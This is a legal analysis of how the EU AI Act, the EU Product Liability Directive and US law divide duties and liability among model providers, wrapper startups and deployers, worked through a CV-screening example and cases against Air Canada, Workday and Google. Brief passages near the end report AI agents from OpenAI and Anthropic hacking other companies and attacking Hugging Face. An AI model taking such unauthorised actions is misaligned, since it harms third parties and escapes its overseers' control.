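|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against model providers; chatbots must tell users they are AI; new systems must mark the content they generate |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material; marking duties for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
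| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in sensitive areas, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

"High-risk" is a legal category tied to sensitive areas that include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants clearly belongs in it, but other cases are harder to classify. The Commission published draft guidelines on the category on 19 May 2026 (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*), and they were still a draft in September.

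A startup that launches its hiring tool before December 2027 may have even longer to comply. The European Commission says the Act generally applies to high-risk systems launched before that date only if someone significantly modifies them.

### Two kinds of provider

The Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. The provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a company that gives its system away free is also a provider.

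A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A wrapper company adds these components, so it is the provider of the finished system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that builds a foundation model into a tool for screening job applicants.

One company can provide both a model and a system. OpenAI provides the GPT model and ChatGPT, a system built on it. Microsoft's Copilot has also used a GPT model, but Microsoft is the provider of Copilot.

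The Act also has duties for deployers, but people using AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers.

The Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. An American startup could run its hiring tool in Ohio and still have to comply if a supermarket in Spain used the rankings. It is uncertain how far this rule reaches. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission does not want "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use to trigger the duties on its own, but that the Commission has not explained how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised.

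### A CV-screening tool, layer by layer

Suppose a startup rents a model through a cloud platform, builds a tool that ranks CVs, and sells it under its own name to a supermarket chain in Spain. It launches the tool in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the model provider's main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give this to regulators on request. It must give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks, but none of these duties is specifically about hiring.

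The startup, as the system's provider, has the longest list. It must:

- run a risk management process and write technical documentation for the whole tool
- design the tool to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight
- make sure it is suitably accurate and robust
- register it in an EU database and give the supermarket instructions for use
- keep monitoring it after the sale

Before selling the tool, the startup must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the requirements. For hiring tools, the provider can do this itself, so no regulator has to approve the tool before it reaches applicants.

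The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the supermarket's duties as a deployer. It must follow the startup's instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. If the supermarket controls the data that goes into the tool, it must ensure that data is relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and inform its workers and their representatives if the tool will affect them.

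OpenAI's terms require human review from the startup, not the supermarket. The Act corrects this weakness by giving the supermarket its own duty of human oversight, which a regulator can enforce.

The supermarket must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them, much longer than the 30 days that AWS stores some traffic. If the logs are on the startup's servers, the startup must keep them instead.

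If the supermarket discovers that the tool may be marking down older applicants even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and tell the startup and the regulator. Unlawful age discrimination could also count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The supermarket would then have to inform the startup immediately, followed by the regulator. The Act does not expressly require the supermarket, which holds the hiring records, to calculate rejection rates by age, but the startup could ask for this in its instructions.

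The Act gives the cloud platform no separate role. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper from the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) treats the platform as one of the startup's suppliers.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model provider, while national authorities would normally supervise the startup and the supermarket. If a fault in the model caused the age bias, the Spanish authority might find it first but would need the AI Office to deal with the model.

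### How another company becomes the provider

The startup was the system's provider from the beginning because it developed the tool and sold it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 25* contains the rules for companies that take over that role later. A distributor, deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of these things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
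2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose. When AI serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, the product's manufacturer becomes the provider if the system carries the manufacturer's name.

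Changing one fact in the CV-screening example can therefore move the longest list of duties to another company:

| Changed fact | Provider of the high-risk system | Position of the earlier provider |
|---|---|---|
| A payroll company sells the tool under its own brand | Payroll company | The startup must help the payroll company comply |
| The startup fine-tunes the rented model before launch | Startup, as before | The model provider keeps its own duties |
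| The supermarket retrains the finished tool in a way the startup had not planned for | Supermarket, if this affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose | The startup must help the supermarket comply |
| The supermarket uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | Probably the supermarket | The chatbot's provider must help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses |

The rebranding rule lets companies divide the obligations differently by contract, so the payroll company could pay the startup to keep doing the compliance work. It is unclear how a regulator would treat such a contract if the startup then failed to do the work. The rule also applies to deployers, so read literally, it might cover a supermarket that only puts its logo on the tool.

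Retraining is a better reason to move the duties to the supermarket. Suppose it retrains the tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If its managers used to favour younger people, the tool could learn to do the same, and the startup would have had no chance to test for it. The supermarket would then have to document and assess a product it had not designed. The startup could spare the supermarket this work by planning for retraining in its original assessment and setting limits on it.

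The chatbot case is the easiest to get into by accident. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider wrote in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If those describe a general assistant, ranking applicants is a new purpose, and Schnurr thinks this would likely make the deployer the provider. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot to rank them might therefore make the supermarket responsible for all of a provider's duties without its legal department knowing. A large employer probably needs to forbid this or buy a tool made for hiring.

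### What the earlier provider and the suppliers owe

When another company takes over as provider, the first one is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing.

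The first provider is exempt from all of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's usage policies probably do not meet this condition, since they require human review, which implies that a customer may use the model for hiring.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the startup and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the startup needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplied items, making clear that the rule covers rented models. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for some of these agreements.

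A standard contract that offers the model "as is" and caps the provider's liability would not satisfy this rule by itself. The Act does not forbid those clauses, but the contract would also have to describe the help the startup will get.

Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless they are general-purpose models. Article 53 excuses most providers of open models from documenting them for downstream companies. A startup that downloads an open model may therefore need a written agreement with a developer that has no duty to give it documentation and may not know the startup exists.

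### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A company that modifies a model can also become a model provider, with the duties in Article 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification should count as a new model. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

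A rough calculation shows how far most startups are from this line. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters in the model × tokens of training text*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are short pieces of text. Suppose the startup fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each:

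*6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations*

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 80,000 times what the startup used.

Model providers often keep the original figure secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate it, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ for the most advanced models and one third of 10²³ for others. The startup would still be about 800 times below the lower threshold. If a company did exceed the threshold, its documentation could focus on what it had changed.

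Teichmann, drawing on earlier work, calls the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's biggest grey areas. He worries that a startup adapting a model for medical diagnosis may not know whether it needs a conformity assessment. The compute test largely settles whether a fine-tuner takes on a model provider's duties. But the need for a conformity assessment depends on what the finished system is for, so a startup selling a high-risk tool needs one even if it has never fine-tuned a model.

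His criticism of what the test measures is stronger. He suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether someone has repurposed it for a high-risk use. A small amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour considerably, such as by making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The compute test would not detect this, although the rules for high-risk systems would still apply if the product were a hiring tool.

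### Information the startup may not get

The startup's risk assessment depends partly on what the model provider tells it. Teichmann writes that the startup usually receives a document about the model, uses it to assess the risks, and then writes its own documentation for the tool. If the provider's document is vague, the startup has to fill the gaps by testing or by asking the provider for more information.

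Teichmann compares the model provider's document to a model card, a format researchers proposed in 2019 that includes test results for different groups of people. Results by age group would be very useful to a startup worried about age bias, but the Act's minimum list for downstream companies does not expressly require them. The list mostly covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, inputs and outputs, and training data. The provider's evaluation results belong in the separate documentation for regulators, so the AI Office could see tests that the startup never receives.

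The startup can still compare pairs of CVs that differ only in age, but it cannot easily find out on its own where the training data came from or whether next month's update will change the rankings. Schnurr points out that suppliers know about planned changes and new risks that their customers may not. He thinks a supplier should at least provide any information the startup needs to comply and cannot reasonably find itself.

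This is a sensible minimum, and he adds limits so that suppliers are not overwhelmed by requests. Each request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and a company should be able to ask for more about a component that affects the risks more. In a CV-screening tool, the model does most of the ranking, so the startup could ask for a lot of information about it.

Suppliers may object that test results are trade secrets, which Article 25 protects. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The Act currently has no separate legal basis for sending it to either one. A contract could probably allow disclosure to a third party, but it is unclear whether a supplier that sent its results only to a regulator would have met its duty to the startup.

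Another gap appears when the startup has no contract with the company that made the model. Article 25 seems to call for a direct agreement with each supplier. On Amazon Bedrock, a startup using Claude has a contract with Anthropic, but one using Alibaba's Qwen may have a contract only with AWS.

Schnurr would solve this with a chain of requests, in which the startup asks AWS and AWS asks Alibaba. He would impose the Article 25 duty only on suppliers that have a direct contract with the startup about the high-risk system. This is more realistic than expecting a small company to find and sign agreements with suppliers it has never heard of. But the startup would get only what AWS obtained. Schnurr also acknowledges that the rules for requests further up the chain are largely missing.

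Even a chain of contracts may not cover every supplier. If an AI agent analysing job applications looks up an applicant's former employer on a search engine, the startup and the search company are connected only while the agent is working. The search company may never learn that it contributed to a hiring decision, and the startup could not realistically negotiate an agreement with every website its agent might visit.

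Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed the product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. He fears that uncertain or excessive duties would otherwise make suppliers withdraw from areas such as medicine. CERRE's members include Microsoft, and several members supported or commented on the project. Schnurr wrote in a personal capacity, but this proposal would suit large suppliers. If every leading model provider ruled out high-risk uses, startups building hiring tools would have to abandon them, use weaker models or break their contracts.

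Some companies already have duties that they can fulfil only with a supplier's help. Since August 2026, providers of new generative systems have had to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. For plain text, one of the main techniques subtly changes which words the model produces. A wrapper company that rents its model usually cannot do this itself, yet the duty applies to the wrapper company and not directly to the model provider. Slaughter and May report that wrapper companies are asking model providers for help. Anthropic has announced a technique, partly because companies that sell their own chatbots need one anyway. Wrapper companies can benefit from that, but they cannot count on a provider wanting to build everything else they need.

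### Guidelines and enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the series of companies behind an AI product. They were due in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission also planned separate guidelines on substantial modification. There was no sign of final value-chain guidelines by early December 2026. Startups still have a year before the high-risk rules apply, but a company launching a tool when they do should be negotiating with its suppliers now.

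Enforcement has begun with the model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from them, test their models, require changes, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those are not enough.

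The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them less simple than the title suggested. The questions covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, and by 1 September the Commission had contacted dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

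In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to those incidents.

These cases are about how model providers control their own models, so they don't test how Article 25 divides duties. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so regulators cannot punish a startup or an employer for breaking them. Once the rules apply, fines for small companies may be modest. The Act caps a small business's fine at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, so a startup with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €60,000 for breaking its main high-risk duties. Other laws, including the EU Product Liability Directive, determine whether a rejected applicant could also sue.

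A startup that cannot get information from its model provider can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a European Commission reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The office promises confidentiality, but complaining is still risky for a startup that depends on one model. If only a few customers have asked the provider for a particular test result, the provider may be able to guess who complained.

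## Whom can an injured person hold liable?

An injured person has the best chance against the company they dealt with, even if another company built its software. Claims against companies further up the chain are possible but less certain. One US court has let job applicants sue a software vendor, and another let a mother sue Google as the alleged maker of a component in a chatbot app. The court in the first case has not decided whether the software discriminated, and the second case settled. New EU rules for products marketed from 9 December 2026 go further, because they can make the maker of a faulty component pay for the whole injury. But they don't cover discrimination, so they wouldn't help a rejected job applicant.

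### The deployer: Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

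In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

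The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found the airline careless, noting that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He did not say what reasonable care would have required, so a company that regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies might have a better defence.

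The decision does not identify who built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system it was. The decision therefore leaves open whether the airline could have recovered the money from a supplier. Moffatt would probably have had more trouble suing a supplier directly, since Moffatt had no commercial relationship with one. But Moffatt could hold Air Canada liable without suing a supplier or finding out whose software it was.

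A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on terms in its contract with passengers without giving the tribunal a copy. Lawyers elsewhere have still taken up the tribunal's reasoning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case on a deployer's responsibility for what its automated systems do.

### The software vendor: Workday's hiring tools

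Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Mobley's difficulty in suing Workday was that US employment discrimination law mainly applies to employers. But *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the main statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, allowed Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

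Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims were about disparate impact, so Mobley does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

The agent theory depended on what the software allegedly did. Lin accepted that it was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. A company that only stores applications in a database would be much harder to sue on this basis.

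An agent normally acts under someone else's control, which is hard to show when employers cannot see how the software ranks people. Chang argues that the law requires only a right to control the agent, and that an employer still has that right even if it rarely uses it. The employer can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. This is a reasonable reading of general agency law, but the power to switch off a tool is a weak form of control, and a higher court could require more.

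In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over forty can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be enormous.

Workday's most promising defence may be one unrelated to AI. HR Dive reports that the company argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way. The California court had ruled the opposite way in 2017, but Workday contended that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on deference to agencies had undermined that ruling. Lin was not persuaded, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. If a higher court sided with Workday, most of the applicants could lose their claims, but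 the ruling that a vendor can be an agent could still stand.

Chang argues that the agent theory is safer because it rests on the words of the statutes and the common law. It does not depend on support from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, which withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. An executive order that April told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private applicants can still bring them.

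In June 2026, Lin extended the case by allowing claims under California's employment discrimination law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not each employer is also liable. The law may also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

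None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. They mean that the applicants may try to prove it.

Employers may also be liable. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that Workday had to hand over its customer list, and warns of claims against employers and disputes over indemnities. In the supermarket example, rejected applicants could sue the supermarket, the startup that made the hiring tool, or both.

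The company that rented the model to the startup would be harder to hold liable. Chang focuses on how much weight a vendor's software has in the decision, and the model may do nearly all of the ranking. But agency also requires the employer to agree that the other company will act on its behalf. Employers hired Workday to screen applicants, whereas the supermarket may have no agreement with the model provider and may not even know which model its hiring tool uses.

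### The technology supplier: Google and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The app, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, although Google had not sold the app.

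Google's connection to the app was unusually close. The founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google and left in 2021, after Google refused to release it to the public. In 2023 Google began supplying their new company with computing power and received a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 it licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

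The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, including claims that could make Google liable on two grounds.

The first was component-maker liability, an old part of product law that applies to companies such as the makers of car parts. Under the test that the court used, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

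1. The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
2. The maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The court found Garcia's allegations enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Showing only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough.

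The second route was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia cited Google's research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge. Supplying a routine business service does not count as substantial help, but she alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

At this stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. Google disputed them, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson denying that the company made the app "or any component part of it".

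The court also declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, a protection that could block claims like Garcia's. It allowed the product claims because they concerned alleged defects in the app's design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* quotes the court's reasoning that these defects made the harmful conversations possible.

In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms were secret and that the filings contained no admission of liability. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise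 the agreement or ask to reopen it. No appeals court reviewed the component ruling, so it remains one trial court's view of one set of allegations.

The case against Google is still useful for thinking about rented models. A model that a wrapper company rents and builds its product around is more clearly a component than anything Google was alleged to have supplied. But a provider that sells the same access to thousands of customers has participated less in the design of any one product than Google allegedly did. It also looks more like a routine supplier, which would make aiding and abetting hard to prove. To hold the provider liable, an injured person would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

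The talking teddy bear Kumma shows how difficult that could be. OpenAI could argue that the toymaker's design was at fault, because the other bear that used the same model refused most of the same questions. A family could reply that Kumma behaved worst in long conversations, where OpenAI had admitted its safeguards could be less reliable.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive largely settles some of the questions that *Garcia* left open. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. An injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

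The directive now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. A wrapper company that sells an AI product under its own name is therefore a manufacturer. The directive also covers components, including software and digital services that a product needs to work, so a rented model can count as a component.

Suppose a talking toy gives a child instructions for lighting a match, and the child is badly burned. The family can claim from the toymaker if the toy is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the toymaker is outside the EU, as FoloToy is, the family can also claim from the company that imported the toy. If a defect in the model made the toy defective, the family can also claim from the model provider.

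Liability is joint and several, so the family could recover the full amount from the model provider even if the toymaker was mostly to blame or had gone bankrupt. The model provider could not rely on the liability cap in its contract with the toymaker, because the directive does not let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract.

The provider has a defence, possibly a decisive one, if the defect came from the toy's design or the toymaker's instructions. Explaining how to light a match is a good answer for an adult on a camping trip, so the model might not be defective. The toymaker's mistake was to put the model in a child's toy without adequate limits.

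Bad advice may also not count as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper health tip that had injured a reader, because the advice was separate from the newspaper as a physical object. A toymaker could try the same argument, though it should be weaker for a toy whose whole function is to talk.

It is difficult for a family to prove that a model was defective without access to the model's logs or test results. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and to present it in an understandable form. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can then try to rebut that presumption.

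*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that faulty updates and missing security updates can also make a company liable, as long as it still controls the software. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds software with AI tools, argues that these rules matter more to small software businesses than the EU AI Act does. That may be right for a company whose product could injure someone or destroy their files, but it is wrong for a company that sells a hiring tool.

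The directive covers only certain kinds of harm. These now include psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy. Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant in Spain would have to rely on national discrimination law, and a customer like Moffatt would need an ordinary claim for careless advice. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate AI liability law that would have helped people prove some of these other claims.

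John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University whom JURIST quotes on cases like Garcia's, thinks that making companies pay without proof of fault could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His reason is that courts see the injuries but not the wider benefits. The requirement to prove a defect answers part of this objection, since a company is not liable for every injury that involves its product.

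### The exception for small software makers

When one company has paid an injured person, it can usually seek a contribution from the others under national law. This is called recourse. The directive makes an exception for small companies that supply software as a component. The manufacturer that uses the software cannot seek recourse from its maker if two conditions are met:

- The software maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market, which under EU rules generally means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.
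- The manufacturer agreed in the contract to give up its right of recourse.

A four-person company that supplies speech recognition to a large toymaker could therefore negotiate this protection, but an injured child's family could still sue the supplier directly.

The exception does little for a typical wrapper company, because its supplier is usually much larger. If a court orders a startup to pay for a defect in a rented model, the directive leaves the startup's recourse against the model provider to national law. The cap and the indemnity in their contract could still leave the startup with nearly all the loss.

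### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text covered products marketed "after 9 December", which excluded that day. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), a correction in the EU's official journal, changed this to "after 8 December". Products marketed earlier generally stay under the old rules.

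Many countries will be late in putting the directive into national law. The table combines Reed Smith's survey from about August, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with later news from Germany and Austria.

| Countries | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania | Had adopted the new rules by August |
| Germany | The Bundestag passed its law in October |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills were in parliament in August, with adoption expected in autumn |
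| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden | Had draft laws in August |
| Austria | Had no government bill in parliament on 4 December |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Had taken only early steps in August |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in August |

Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the German vote on product liability reform. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, confirmed that the law passed that week.

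These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A family in Spain might therefore have a weaker claim against a model provider than a family in Hungary with the same toy.

The rules will also differ slightly between countries, even after every country has adopted them. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for presuming a defect, which may conflict with the directive. Finland also plans to keep companies liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, whereas Germany generally allows this as a defence. That defence could matter for AI because providers often discover how a model can fail only after many people have used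 it.

### State law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national law, so the outcome often depends on the state. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This would rule out the argument Rivers thought Air Canada was making, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

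AB 316 does not create a new right to sue or remove other defences. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The supermarket cannot defend itself by blaming its hiring tool, but it can argue that the startup was at fault, and the startup can argue that the model provider was.

How much this blame matters depends on the state's rules for dividing damages. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so each defendant pays only its own share. California keeps it for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but not for pain and suffering.

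Suppose an injured person loses $5 million, of which $1 million is economic loss and $4 million is for pain and suffering. A court finds a bankrupt startup 90% at fault and a model provider 10% at fault. In California, the provider would owe:

*$1 million + 10% × $4 million = $1.4 million*

The table compares this with Florida and the EU, assuming the same loss and that the provider is liable in each place.

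| Claim | Provider pays | Injured person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in Florida | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Negligence in California | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Defective component under the EU directive | $5 million | $0 |

Garcia's case was in Florida, so even a victory at trial might have made Google pay only for its own share of the fault.

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots such as Character.AI. Among other duties, it requires the company that offers the chatbot to the public to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. Users injured by a violation can sue that company. A family in California would not first have to work out who supplied the model, but the law gives them no new claim against the supplier.

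Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave developers and deployers separate duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the Act until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. Both versions leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, so neither gives a rejected applicant a new right to sue.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and singled out Colorado's law for criticism. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also does not change the ordinary state laws on negligence, defective products and discrimination that most injured people would use. Six months after it was issued, Judge Lin allowed the claims against Workday under California's discrimination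 law.

California has also sued a model provider over the provider's own conduct. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of testing experimental models without adequate safeguards. Agents running on those models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. No customer had built a product on the models, so the case will not decide what OpenAI owes when another company's product built on its models hurts someone.

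## Why does responsibility get lost between layers, and does the banking lesson carry over to AI?

Responsibility gets lost because each company in a chain controls and sees only part of the product, and people hesitate to blame a company for something it could not see. This happened among Synapse's banks. The same conditions exist in AI, but the banking remedy is harder to copy there. Regulators could put the main duties on the sponsor bank because the bank had a licence to protect and no app company could take deposits without one. A model provider usually has no such licence, and a company that loses access to one model can often use another.

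This comparison of the two industries is an argument, not an established view among scholars. Awrey writes about banks, while the research on AI supply chains grew out of older worries about computer systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of the overlap by examining how financial regulation and other rules work when the regulated firm relies on someone else's AI.

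### Many hands

The theory of how responsibility gets lost began with government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

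This test gives sensible answers in some of the cases here. The Evolve manager who discussed the mismatched ledgers with Synapse in 2022 knew enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI did not cause the teddy bear Kumma to explain how to light a match, because Mistral's model produced that answer. But under this test, honest ignorance is an excuse, so if a chain of companies keeps each of them ignorant, each of them is excused.

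In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. Developers can treat bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it had made a choice, and companies can own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

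All of them are easy to find in AI. A contract that rents out a model "as is" treats errors as normal and leaves the customer to deal with them. The Dutch tax authority tried blaming the computer after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was at fault. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument.

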